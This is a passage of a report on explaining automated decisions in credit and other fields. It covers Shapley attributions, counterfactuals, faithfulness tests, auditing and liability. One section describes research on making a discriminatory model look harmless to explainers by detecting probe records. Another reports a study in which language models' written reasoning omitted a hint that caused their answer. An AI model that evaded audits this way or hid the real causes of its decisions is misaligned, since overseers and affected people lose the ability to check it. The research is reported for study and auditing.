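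Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is its real score, and g(z) is its score from the simple formula. Σ is the sum over all the copies. The weight π(z) is largest for copies close to the original, so errors on those copies count most. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the number of factors small. If g is a weighted sum of the facts, its weights serve as the reasons.

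Changing only the definition of "close", which is set by the weight π, can change which of Nora's facts ranks first. Giving each of her four facts either her own value or the trouble-free one produces 16 records. If π halves with every changed fact, the best formula for these records, leaving out the penalty, gives delinquency 3, credit history and utilisation 2.67 each, and inquiries 2.5. If π instead falls to a fifth with every changed fact, credit history and utilisation rise to 3.33 each and overtake delinquency.

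Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), then at the US bank Wells Fargo, reject LIME for adverse action notices in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They object that a refused applicant may be far from any approved one, and a formula that fits around her may not fit that far away. LIME also normally draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, gave LIME the lowest mark for stability, 1 out of 5, though their marks are judgements based on earlier studies, not measurements.

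### Dividing up the difference in scores

Nair and colleagues prefer a feature attribution that accounts for the whole difference between the refused applicant and an approved one, the reference profile. Starting from the reference profile, a program switches one factor at a time to Nora's value and records how much the score rises. The rise can depend on which factors the program has already switched, so it goes through every possible order and takes the average. Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. As a formula:

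φₖ = Σ w(S) × [f(S + k) − f(S)], where w(S) = |S|! × (K − |S| − 1)! ÷ K!

- φₖ is the contribution of factor k, and K is the number of factors.
- S is any group of the other factors, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of factors in it. Σ adds up over all such groups.
- f(S) is the score of a hybrid record with Nora's values for the factors in S and the reference profile's values for the rest. In f(S + k), factor k has Nora's value too.
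- w(S) is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k. The exclamation mark means multiplying together all whole numbers up to the one shown, so 4! is 24, and 0! counts as 1.

The reference profile is an applicant with none of the four problems, who scores −6. The four factors can switch in 24 orders. Delinquency adds 3 in every order and inquiries add 2.5. Credit history adds 4 if utilisation has already switched and nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half the orders, so credit history contributes 2 on average, as does utilisation for the same reason. The contributions of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 add up to 9.5, the difference between −6 and 3.5. The two-reason notice names delinquency and inquiries because their contributions are the largest.

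For K factors, the program has to score 2 to the power K hybrid records, which is 16 for Nora's four factors. Nair and colleagues consider about twenty factors manageable. A lender whose model has 120 inputs, like Ines's bank, would have to merge inputs first or use an approximation.

Merging related inputs also prevents a notice from repeating the same reason. Nair and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for 50,000 card customers, with ten inputs. For one applicant with an estimated 86% chance of default, three overlapping measures of overdue debt accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference in scores, and length of credit history accounted for 27%. A four-reason notice would have mentioned overdue debt three times. After they merged the ten inputs into five, overdue debt accounted for 76% and credit history for 30%. The shares exceed 100% because her balances counted slightly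 in her favour.

### The smallest change that leads to approval

For a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the altered record x′ that is closest to the applicant's record x and still passes. Wachter and colleagues suggested measuring the distance roughly like this:

minimise Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ÷ mⱼ, subject to f(x′) ≤ 0

Here xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the values of fact j in the two records, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts. Dividing by mⱼ, a measure of how much the fact typically varies between people, puts dollars and months on a common scale. The condition f(x′) ≤ 0 requires the altered record to score no higher than the lender's cut-off.

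Nora would still be refused if she fixed only one of the two problems in her notice. Without the missed payments she would score 0.5, and without the inquiries 1.0. With lower utilisation alone, she would score −0.5 and get the card. A longer credit history alone would have the same effect, but she can pay down a card much sooner than she can build ten years of history. The practical advice is therefore to reduce her utilisation, which isn't in the notice.

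If she fixed both of the problems the notice names, she would score −2 and pass, but one change would have been enough.

Finding a counterfactual is easy with four yes-or-no facts, but *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that it is much harder in general. Some kinds of counterfactual are short and informative but do not always exist. Other kinds always exist, but there can be very many of them. Both are usually impractical to compute exactly, except in restricted settings such as Nora's.

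### One model, several notices

The lender could also compare Nora with an approved customer who has high utilisation but a long credit history. This customer also scores −6, because high utilisation adds nothing without a short history. The difference is still 9.5, but the Shapley formula divides it differently. Utilisation gets 0, since it is high for both women. Credit history gets the full 4, because switching it to Nora's value now adds 4 in every order. The notice therefore names credit history and delinquency, although the model and Nora's data are the same as before.

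A third reference profile completely reverses the original notice. The highest passing score in this example is −0.5, which applicants get if they have missed payments and many inquiries but not both a short history and high utilisation. If the lender compares Nora with one of these applicants who has a long history and low utilisation, delinquency and inquiries contribute nothing, and credit history and utilisation account for the whole 4-point difference.

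| Method | Credit history | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Reasons named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, reference with no problems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Shapley, reference with high utilisation | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | Credit history, delinquency |
| Shapley, reference that only just passes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Credit history, utilisation |
| Local surrogate, weight falls to a fifth per change | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3 | 2.5 | Credit history, utilisation |
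| Nearest counterfactual she can act on | – | Lower it | – | – | Utilisation |

### Whom should the lender compare her with?

Nair and colleagues list several options for the reference profile, including an applicant with excellent values on every factor, one with median values, and the nearest point at which the refused applicant would pass. Any of them works mathematically. In their demonstration they used a strong profile with a 1.6% chance of default, although the cut-off for refusal was 25%.

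Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purposes of the notice favour a reference much closer to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who met the standard. Congress also wanted notices to teach rejected applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient", according to a passage from the legislative history quoted by Barocas and colleagues. An applicant learns this better from a comparison with people who only just passed than from one with an ideal customer.

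This is a good argument, but it doesn't fully settle whom to compare a refused applicant with. The official interpretation also allows a comparison with all applicants, many of whom are nowhere near the cut-off. Even a lender that looks only at people who just passed has to decide which of them to use. Sudjianto and Burakov tested the effect of that choice on simulated credit records. For each refused applicant, they first drew 50 people at random from those who had just passed, then chose the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to her. The leading reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. When they instead kept the same 50 people but replaced the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation, it changed for only about 7%.

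In the most pronounced case of its kind, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and had used 53% of her credit card limits. In the comparison with the random group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a total difference of 1.76, other factors partly offset it, and her card use made a slightly negative contribution. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, but they had used only 27% of their limits on average. In the comparison with that group, her card use contributed the most, at 1.14, and the contribution of delinquency fell to 0.61.

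A correctly calculated reason can look odd, as in the same case. When she was compared with the random group, the length of her credit history made the second-largest contribution, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulation deliberately included an unusual pattern in which, among people with high utilisation, those with young credit files were less risky. If the notice gave just "length of credit history" as a reason, she would naturally assume hers was too short.

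Choosing a reference profile is harder because the law also has another purpose. Shanklin and colleagues explain that Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making creditors state the basis of their decisions. A factor contributes nothing to the explanation when the applicant and the reference profile share it. If a model lowered the scores of everyone in a neighbourhood and the lender compared a refused resident with approved neighbours, the neighbourhood would never appear among the reasons. Very similar reference profiles may therefore show an applicant what to improve but hide factors that counted against everyone like her.

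None of these figures measures how much a fact reveals about the risk of default. Missed payments, inquiries and high utilisation are often signs of the same financial trouble. Sudjianto and Burakov found that use of credit cards contributed an average of 0.42 to the score difference of refused applicants, but added only 0.19 to the evidence of default once the rest of the record was known. Both figures use the same scale, the logarithm of the odds of default. A lender that wanted to justify a refusal, not just explain its score, would also need the second figure.

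### Factors that count only together

The Shapley formula splits the 4 points between credit history and utilisation because neither is more responsible for them, and giving each the full 4 would count the same points twice. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this supports the resulting ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the score difference. Regulation B does not define the term that way. Creditors must disclose the actual principal reasons but don't have to quantify them, and this duty does not determine how to rank factors that work jointly.

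The educational purpose counts against the split. If the credit bureau had recorded Nora's utilisation wrongly, that error alone would have caused the refusal, but the original notice would have given her no reason to check the entry. The aim of EU law also counts against the split, because an applicant who wants to contest a refusal most needs to know which facts could have reversed it.

The lender could instead rank each factor by how far the score would fall if only that factor changed. Credit history and utilisation would then get 4 each and come first in Nora's notice. But this ranking fails with a different kind of model. Suppose the model added 4 points if an applicant had a short history, high utilisation or both. If Nora corrected only one of them, the 4 points would remain. Each factor would therefore get 0, and the notice might mention neither, although together they add 4 points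 to her score. The Shapley formula still gives each of them 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice give a reason to object to the Shapley ranking but don't supply a rule to replace it.

A lender could avoid both problems by treating the pair as a single factor, much as Nair and colleagues do with overlapping inputs. The pair then gets 4 under either model, and Nora's notice would begin with "short credit history combined with high card use". This is practical for a model with a few known combinations, but a model built from hundreds of decision trees may contain too many to name.

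### Hidden assumptions

Barocas and colleagues see a different idea of respect behind each method. A person learns from principal reasons which factors dominated the decision, as a matter of fair procedure, and from a counterfactual how her choices could change the next decision. Nora could use both, and a lender could put both in one letter, but with either she would be relying on assumptions not stated in the letter.

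The first assumption is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do with reasonable effort. An applicant might qualify with $5,000 more income or with six more months in her job. If earning the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she would do better to wait. A program that compares only the two numbers cannot account for that effort.

To compare changes in unlike facts, computer scientists usually divide each change by how much that fact typically varies in the data. Two changes that come out the same size are equally unusual, but they may not be equally difficult to make. If credit utilisation differs widely between customers, the program treats a large reduction as a small step, even for someone with no money to spare.

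Advice about one decision can also do harm elsewhere in a person's life. If Nora tries to limit her credit inquiries, she may stop comparing offers and take a more expensive car loan. Finally, the advice is based on the assumptions that the model will stay the same while she acts on it, that improving a factor further always helps, and that the only outcomes are yes and no. But the lender may replace the model before she pays down her card, or approve her at a much higher rate than she expected.

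A lender could tailor its advice to deal with some of this, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it would then have to learn more about the applicant's life, which would intrude on her privacy. It would also have to decide what was good for her, in the name of her autonomy. Offering many alternative explanations would leave the choice to her, but would gradually reveal the model. Nora's lender would reveal much of its model just by telling her what she would have scored with each of her four facts changed on its own.

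### Simplifying the model itself

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand. She reasoned that a simplified explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, the organisation could use the explanation in place of the model. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

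Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and when they do, at least one is likely to be simple. In her example, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, the secret program in the *Loomis* case. She proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well, or at least that sellers of black boxes should have to report how accurate a readable model would be.

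Nora's lender already uses a model simple enough to explain to a customer in two sentences. The trouble began only when the lender reduced it to two short phrases. A simple model helps applicants if the lender shows it to them, but US law does not require lenders to do so.

The usual objection to simple models is that they lose accuracy by missing combinations of facts. Sudjianto and Burakov recently supported this with a simulation in which the effect of a young credit file depended on credit utilisation. The fixed values behind an ordinary scorecard gave the correct direction of the effect in only 28% of the cases where the age of the file mattered, compared with 99% for estimates based on a complex model. However, they deliberately built this combination into the data, and a lender that knew about it could add it to a scorecard as an extra category. The simulation also does not show how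 often such combinations occur in real credit data.

Nair and colleagues tested an intermediate approach. They trained one neural network without restrictions and another with restrictions that, for example, prevented more missed payments from improving an applicant's score. On new cases, the restricted network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the unrestricted one. The restrictions did not reduce accuracy here, and they would rule out reasons like the 24-year credit history in the other simulation. But the data were again simulated, and people still cannot read a restricted neural network. The result therefore supports only part of Rudin's argument.

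On this evidence, the loss of accuracy depends on the data, and a lender can measure it by building both models. Rudin's weaker proposal would require organisations to do this. It seems reasonable to ask this of a lender before it sends applicants reasons that depend so heavily on a choice of comparison.

SCHUFA is trying a simpler model on a large scale with its new twelve-criteria score, which it has been phasing in since spring 2026. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig calls the criteria only supposedly transparent. With twelve factors, an exact Shapley calculation needs just 4,096 hybrid records, whereas it wasn't feasible for the old scores. If each criterion adds its own points regardless of the others, SCHUFA wouldn't need the calculation. It could send people all twelve results next to the best possible ones, and nobody would have to pick a reference profile or decide which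 two reasons to name. If the criteria affect each other's points, a list of their names would leave consumers with the same problem as Nora. Comparing how well the old and new scores predict default for the same people would also directly test Rudin's claim about accuracy.

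## How can anyone tell whether a simplified explanation is true?

The person who receives an explanation usually cannot tell whether it is true. The direct way to check is to change some facts in her record and run the model again, but usually only the provider and the deployer can do that. An auditor with access to the model can test an explanation, but the standard tests sometimes give conflicting results about which of two explanations is better. An explanation that passes these tests describes the model correctly, but the model may still be wrong about the person.

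### Three tests of faithfulness

Computer scientists call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model behaves on the case being explained. In three common tests of faithfulness, the tester alters the record of the case, runs the model again and compares the scores. Here x is the original record and s(x) is its score, where a higher score favours refusal.

Infidelity tests a feature attribution φ, which gives each fact a number for its contribution:

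infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

I is a change to the record x. φ·I is the fall in the score that the contributions predict for that change, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. The tester tries various changes and averages the squared differences between the predicted and actual falls, so a lower result is better.

The other two tests apply to a list of reasons, R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(xᴿ)

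comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

To test sufficiency, the tester keeps the facts on the list and neutralises all the others, which gives the record xᴿ. If the listed facts were enough to produce the result, the score hardly falls, so a smaller fall is better. To test comprehensiveness, the tester neutralises the listed facts and keeps the rest, which gives x∖R. If the result depended on the listed facts, the score falls a long way, so a larger fall is better. Jay DeYoung and colleagues designed both tests in 2020 for programs that classify text, where a tester can neutralise a word by deleting it. In a credit record, the tester has to replace each neutralised fact with a value from a comparison case.

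Nora, whose lender refused her a credit card, scored 3.5 against a cut-off of 0. Her short credit history and high utilisation added 4 points to her score, but only in combination. The table shows tests of three of the explanations already calculated for her. To neutralise a fact, the tester replaces Nora's value with that of an applicant who doesn't have that problem.

| Explanation | Reasons named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
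|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, reference with no problems | Delinquency, inquiries | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Shapley, reference with high utilisation | Credit history, delinquency | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Local surrogate, weight falls to a fifth per change | Credit history, utilisation | 0.22 | 5.5 | 4 |

In the first row, the contributions are 2 for credit history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. Neutralising these facts one at a time lowers the score by 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, so the squared errors are 4, 4, 0 and 0, with an average of 2. If Nora had only the two problems named in the notice, she would score −0.5, 4 below her real score. Without those two problems, she would score −2, 5.5 below her real score.

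Each test ranks a different explanation first. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of the three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Their example uses an ordinary model with four yes-or-no facts, in which adding a fact never lowers the score.

They argue that the tests disagree because an explanation does not make clear what it means. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depended on those facts, or that those facts were enough to produce it. Nora would not have been refused for any two of her problems alone, so a notice that gives two reasons is false if it means that they were enough. If the notices mean only that the decision depended on the reasons listed, all three in the table are true, because she would have passed without the problems each one names.

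The result also depends on which comparison case the tester chooses. The second explanation has an infidelity of 4 in the table, but it would score a perfect 0 if the tester neutralised facts by replacing Nora's values with those of the customer used to calculate the explanation. That customer's utilisation is as high as Nora's, so replacing it changes nothing, which is consistent with the explanation. A lender can therefore get a perfect score by testing its explanations against the same reference profile it used to calculate them.

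### What an agreement rate leaves out

A deployer that uses a surrogate model may report only how often the surrogate and the real model agree. Even at 96% agreement, 400 out of 10,000 people get reasons from a model that would have decided their case the other way. If a bank refused 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants and 200 of the 400 disagreements were among them, one in ten refused applicants would get reasons from a surrogate that would have approved them.

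A bank that explains its decisions with a simpler surrogate model can run both models on every case to find applicants whom the real model refuses but the surrogate approves. It can then explain those refusals in some other way. Cases in which both models refuse the same person for different reasons are harder to find. The real model might refuse an applicant for missed payments and the surrogate for her short time in the job. This would count as agreement, but her refusal letter would give the wrong reason.

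Researchers and developers often don't check explanations closely. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 papers on explainable AI, only 5% of which explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation of the methods. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who use such methods and found that 11.6% had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, but expected them to be because they matched what the respondents already believed. Matching existing beliefs is a poor test, since an explanation is most valuable when a model relies on something nobody expected.

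### Making a discriminatory model look harmless

A deployer can also mislead on purpose. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described a technique they called fairwashing. Suppose a lender's model treats women worse than men. The lender has a program generate many short lists of rules that imitate the model, then picks one that closely matches the model's decisions but treats women and men more equally. It presents this list as the explanation. The agreement rate is high and every rule looks innocent, but the model still discriminates.

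A year later, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to fool LIME and a second popular program, SHAP, which estimates Shapley contributions. Both programs feed the model altered records, many of which describe impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these records. Their system used a discriminatory model for real people and a harmless one for any record the detector flagged. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly received the harmless model's answers and reported harmless reasons. The method worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

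One defence is to use only realistic records, which a detector cannot distinguish from real ones. In related work in 2020, Christopher Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier someone can build another that performs the same on the data but produces manipulated explanations. They also proposed changes to existing methods that make this much harder. Sovrano and colleagues rated resistance to manipulation on their five-point scale, giving LIME 1 and SHAP 4. DiCE, a program that produces counterfactuals, also got 4, but only 1 for stability. These scores compare the methods but do not show that any of them is safe.

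Even with this trick, the model has to discriminate against real applicants to do any harm. An auditor can therefore ignore the explanation program and check for discrimination by comparing the scores of real men and women with similar records.

### Can a deployer mislead without cheating?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a deployer doesn't need tricks like these. In most situations where the law requires an explanation, the interests of the person receiving it conflict with those of the organisation providing it. Ines wants grounds to contest her refusal, but the bank would rather she didn't. Since there is no uniquely correct post-hoc explanation, the bank can try different methods and settings until it finds reasons that are hard to dispute. It could defend each choice on technical grounds.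 The paper concludes that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the aims of transparency laws.

The argument is very strong against surrogates and lists of main reasons, as the different notices for Nora show, but weaker against counterfactuals. Anyone who can run the model can check whether "You would have got the card with lower utilisation" is true. The lender can still choose among many true statements, and it may not choose the one that helps Nora's case. It would have less choice if it had to fix its method and reference profile before it saw any applications, because it could not switch methods for an applicant who might sue.

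In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) claim that post-hoc methods also cannot certify that a model weighs factors the same way for different groups. For example, a model could approve two applicants who differ only in their ethnic group, but count debt more heavily against one of them. Tests that compare only outcomes would miss this. Ruling it out would require knowing what the model would do if only the person's group changed, and records of past decisions do not show this without further assumptions about causes.

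An auditor can partly check an explanation by changing the person's race and rerunning the model, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed. But many lenders leave ethnic group out of their models, though postcodes or shopping habits may still act as proxies for it. The auditor then has to decide which of those facts should change along with the group, and no explanation program can make that decision.

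### A true explanation of a wrong decision

Suppose Ines's bank sends her a counterfactual explanation that is perfectly faithful to its model: with €20 more income a month, she would have got the loan. She thinks it absurd to treat her differently from an applicant who earns €20 more. If she is right, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may have been to approve the other applicant.

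Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove a general version of this point for three popular kinds of explanation. A counterfactual can conflict with the intuition that similar people deserve the same decision. An explanation from LIME can conflict with the intuition that a fact should count in a certain direction, for example by showing that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. Anchors looks for a short rule such that similar records meeting it almost always get the same decision, and a reader may think the rule is a bad reason for refusing anyone. Even if the reader's intuition is correct, the conflict proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Most models make such errors, so this is not enough to overturn the decision about her.

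They also distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. In the first, Ines would have repaid the loan. In the second, her true data, properly assessed, put her risk within the bank's limit. A bank can avoid every mistake of the second kind and still refuse people who would have repaid, because it can only estimate risks.

Three kinds of evidence bear on the decision itself:

- Wrong data. If the bureau's records still show the closed store card as open, and the model approves Ines once somebody corrects this, the refusal was a mistake by the bank's own standard.
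- Relevant facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating could produce her drafts and the version history of her essay.
- Disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they build a model, and other choices would have produced a different model that performs just as well. Suppose that of 100 such models, 70 would refuse Ines and 30 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. The bank would then need some reason to trust its own model more than the others.

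To use the first kind of evidence, Ines needs to know what the model would have decided with the right data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, which would let them enter a limited number of alternative values and see the result.

They argue that people in the EU already have some legal rights to such evidence. Their argument is good for wrong data, because the GDPR lets people see their data and have errors corrected. What-if access resembles the counterfactual the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The argument is harder to make for the 100 models, because that judgment concerns the procedure the controller actually applied and does not require a bank to build 99 models it never used.

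### A language model explaining its own decision

More and more organisations use language models to write explanations. Sometimes the model also made the decision, for example by ranking job applications. When somebody asks it for reasons, it generates more text, and nothing guarantees that this text describes what caused the ranking.

To measure how often an explanation leaves out the cause of a decision, researchers can introduce a cause themselves. In 2025, a group at the AI company Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers knew that the hint had caused the switch. They then checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did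 so in 39%.

These percentages do not carry over to recruitment today, because much stronger models have since replaced both models and the tests used hints in exam questions rather than facts in job applications. An auditor could still apply the same method to recruitment by submitting the same application under a man's and a woman's name. If the ranking changes and the model's written reasons mention only experience, the reasons are incomplete at best.

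### A language model explaining another system's decision

In other cases a separate system decides and the language model only writes the letter. Arunkumar V (2026) tested this arrangement in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* with 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. The models received the application, the decision and the rules, which should make the task fairly easy.

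Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations gave a true ground for denying the request under the rules. But a true ground is not always useful. In one example, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to exclude the family, yet a language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the housing authority will refuse it again because of the home.

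Arunkumar V therefore also measured how often changing the facts mentioned in an explanation could have reversed the decision. This share ranged from 23% for the weakest model to 99% for the best. For 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, a person who changed the facts mentioned would still have been refused. Letting four of the smaller models reason before answering raised their success rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But most of the reasoning models still fell below 80% when a request had four or more independent grounds for refusal.

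When language models judged whether the reasons stated in such letters were correct, they passed almost every explanation. A strong model that judged whether acting on the explanation would work found the bad ones. Telling the openly available models to list every rule that caused the refusal improved the explanations from all those that had room to improve. The researcher chose the combinations of facts to test rather than sampling real applicants, so the results don't show how many families receive bad letters.

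A language model that turns a feature attribution into prose can also add reasons that the attribution doesn't contain. Suppose a program reports that "length of employment" lowered Ines's score by 12 points. The language model may write that her short time in the job suggests an unstable income. But the program's output contained nothing about instability, and the scoring model may have lowered her score because five years was too long. The deployer has the original numbers and can automatically check the prose against them, including the order and direction of the factors. This check would catch the invented reason, but not an error in the attribution itself.

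### Do readers notice a false explanation?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested explanations of differing accuracy on 200 people. The researchers simulated both the data and the AI system, so they knew the correct explanation and could make others wrong by a set amount. Less accurate explanations made people worse at predicting the AI's decisions, though not at every level of accuracy. Some participants predicted the decisions well but described the wrong rule when asked which one the AI used.

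People's ratings of the explanations matched their ability to predict the decisions only when the explanations were fully correct. A bank therefore learns little about whether its explanations are true by asking customers if its letters were clear, because customers who received a false explanation may also rate it highly.

Readers can judge an explanation better if they have evidence to check it against. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants assessed claims with the help of an AI system, and some found its errors by checking its explanations against the evidence. Participants reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% of the time when it was wrong. The difference is real but small, and most applicants for credit have no evidence about the lender's model to check an explanation against.

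### More trust and fewer appeals

Explanations can also change whether people contest a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, gives the average answers on seven-point scales:

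| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

In one study, explanations built trust mainly by making people feel the process was fair. A sense of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

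The participants only imagined losing a case, and someone facing a real judgment might well appeal whatever the court told her. A larger problem is that the published account mentions no comparison between correct and incorrect rulings, or between true and false explanations. The press release presents higher trust and fewer intended appeals as good news for the legitimacy of courts, which is reasonable if the ruling was right. But if explanations discourage appeals equally in all these cases, they also make wrong rulings less likely to be corrected.

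The usual argument for giving litigants an explanation is that it helps them challenge a decision. *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* (Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a proposed remedy for the difficulty of contesting evidence and legal observations that come from an opaque system. But an explanation might make an appeal easier to write and also make people less inclined to file one. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to give people decisions that contain a known error and count how many challenge them.

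A bank saves money when refused customers don't complain, so the result gives it an incentive to test different versions of its letters and use the one that produces the fewest complaints. This could reduce complaints without making the letters any more accurate.

### What the affected person can check

Ines can check whether the bank has the right data about her and whether its explanation fits what else she knows. That is how CK, the Austrian woman in the phone contract case, discovered that her two results contradicted each other. But Ines cannot check whether the bank ranked the reasons correctly in its letter or left out a more important one.

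A rejected applicant could learn more about whether the bank's explanation is true by comparing her letter with other people's. If the bank told her that five years in a job was too short but approved a colleague with three years and an otherwise similar record, she would have reason to question the explanation. This would not prove it false, because the colleague's record might differ in some way neither of them knows about. A consumer association with thousands of letters would have a better chance of finding a pattern.

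If the bank offers an online tool for trying out other values, the applicant can test the bank's advice directly. But she would have to trust that the tool runs the same model the bank used to refuse her.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor who sees only the letters and the explanation program faces the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe, because the deployer chose both. If she is also allowed to run the model, she can change one fact at a time, calculate the three measures with her own comparison case, and find the people for whom a surrogate disagrees with the real model. She should also compare the model's results with the scores the bank stored when it made the decisions, in case the bank has given her a different version.

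If she also has the training data, she can build other models that perform equally well and count how many would have produced a different decision. She can look for inputs that stand in for ethnic group or sex.

None of these tests shows whether Ines would have repaid the loan, because she never received it. The auditor can only compare the model's predictions with what happened to similar applicants the bank approved, who may differ from those it refused.

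### What a court can check

Judges usually know less about models than an auditor does, but they can order disclosure and appoint an expert, as the court in Vienna did in CK's case. They can also ask the bank's staff how they chose the explanation method and whether they tried others first. A record showing that the bank tested five methods and selected one would be important evidence of the sort of choice that worries Bordt and colleagues.

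A court also has to decide what the law requires the explanation to state. If a statute requires the "principal reasons" for a refusal, an expert can calculate whether the listed facts were enough for the refusal or whether the refusal depended on them, but she cannot decide which of these the statute requires. Without a ruling, two honest experts could correctly apply different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same refusal letter.

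All of this requires the original model. A case can take years, and the bank may replace its model several times before a judge hears it. If the bank kept no copy of the version used to refuse Ines and no record of the data used in the decision, the expert cannot rerun it, and the court has little evidence besides the letter.

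## Who is liable when the explanation is wrong?

The deployer is usually liable for a wrong explanation, because most laws put the duty to explain on the organisation that made the decision. Regulators can fine it heavily. It is harder for the affected person to get compensation, because she must show that the wrong explanation, and not only the refusal, harmed her. The provider, whose software may have produced the error, often pays only if its contract with the deployer requires it. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law on defective products will make it easier to sue software companies, but not over a lost loan or job.

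### Three wrongs

Ines's bank could fail to explain its refusal properly in three ways, which the law treats as different wrongs. It might send her no reasons. It might send false ones, citing her length of employment when missed payments had weighed far more. Or it might refuse her because the credit bureau still lists her closed store card as open, and send a letter so vague that nobody notices the error.

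| Wrong | Who can act | What they must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | The affected person or a regulator | That a duty to explain applied and the deployer did not fulfil it | An order to explain, or a fine |
| A false or misleading explanation | The affected person or a regulator | That the reasons do not match how the deployer decided; for damages, also that she lost something by relying on them | A corrected explanation, a fine, or compensation for wasted effort and missed chances |
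| A harmful decision that a better explanation would have exposed | The affected person | That the decision was wrong, and that a proper explanation would have led someone to correct it | A new decision, or compensation for what the wrong one cost her |

A missing explanation is the easiest failure to prove and usually brings the least compensation. To prove that an explanation is false, Ines needs access to the model or the luck to find a contradiction, as CK did in Austria.

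If she claims for the refusal itself, she also has to prove what people would have done with better information. That is fairly easy with the store card, because she would have recognised the entry at once and the bank could have rerun the model without it. It is much harder if the model gave too much weight to moving house, because a correct explanation would have given her nothing to correct. The bank could also argue that she would never have challenged the refusal. The experiment on AI-assisted court rulings would give that argument some support, because explanations made people less inclined to appeal.

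### What Uber's fine was for

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two breaches of the GDPR, both from 2018 to 2022.

One concerned the automated decisions themselves, which Article 22 prohibits in principle. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers rated the drivers too low. If the ratings stayed low, it blocked the accounts permanently. The authority found that no human took part in these decisions, and a driver with a blocked account earned nothing through Uber.

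The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. It did not accuse Uber of giving drivers false reasons.

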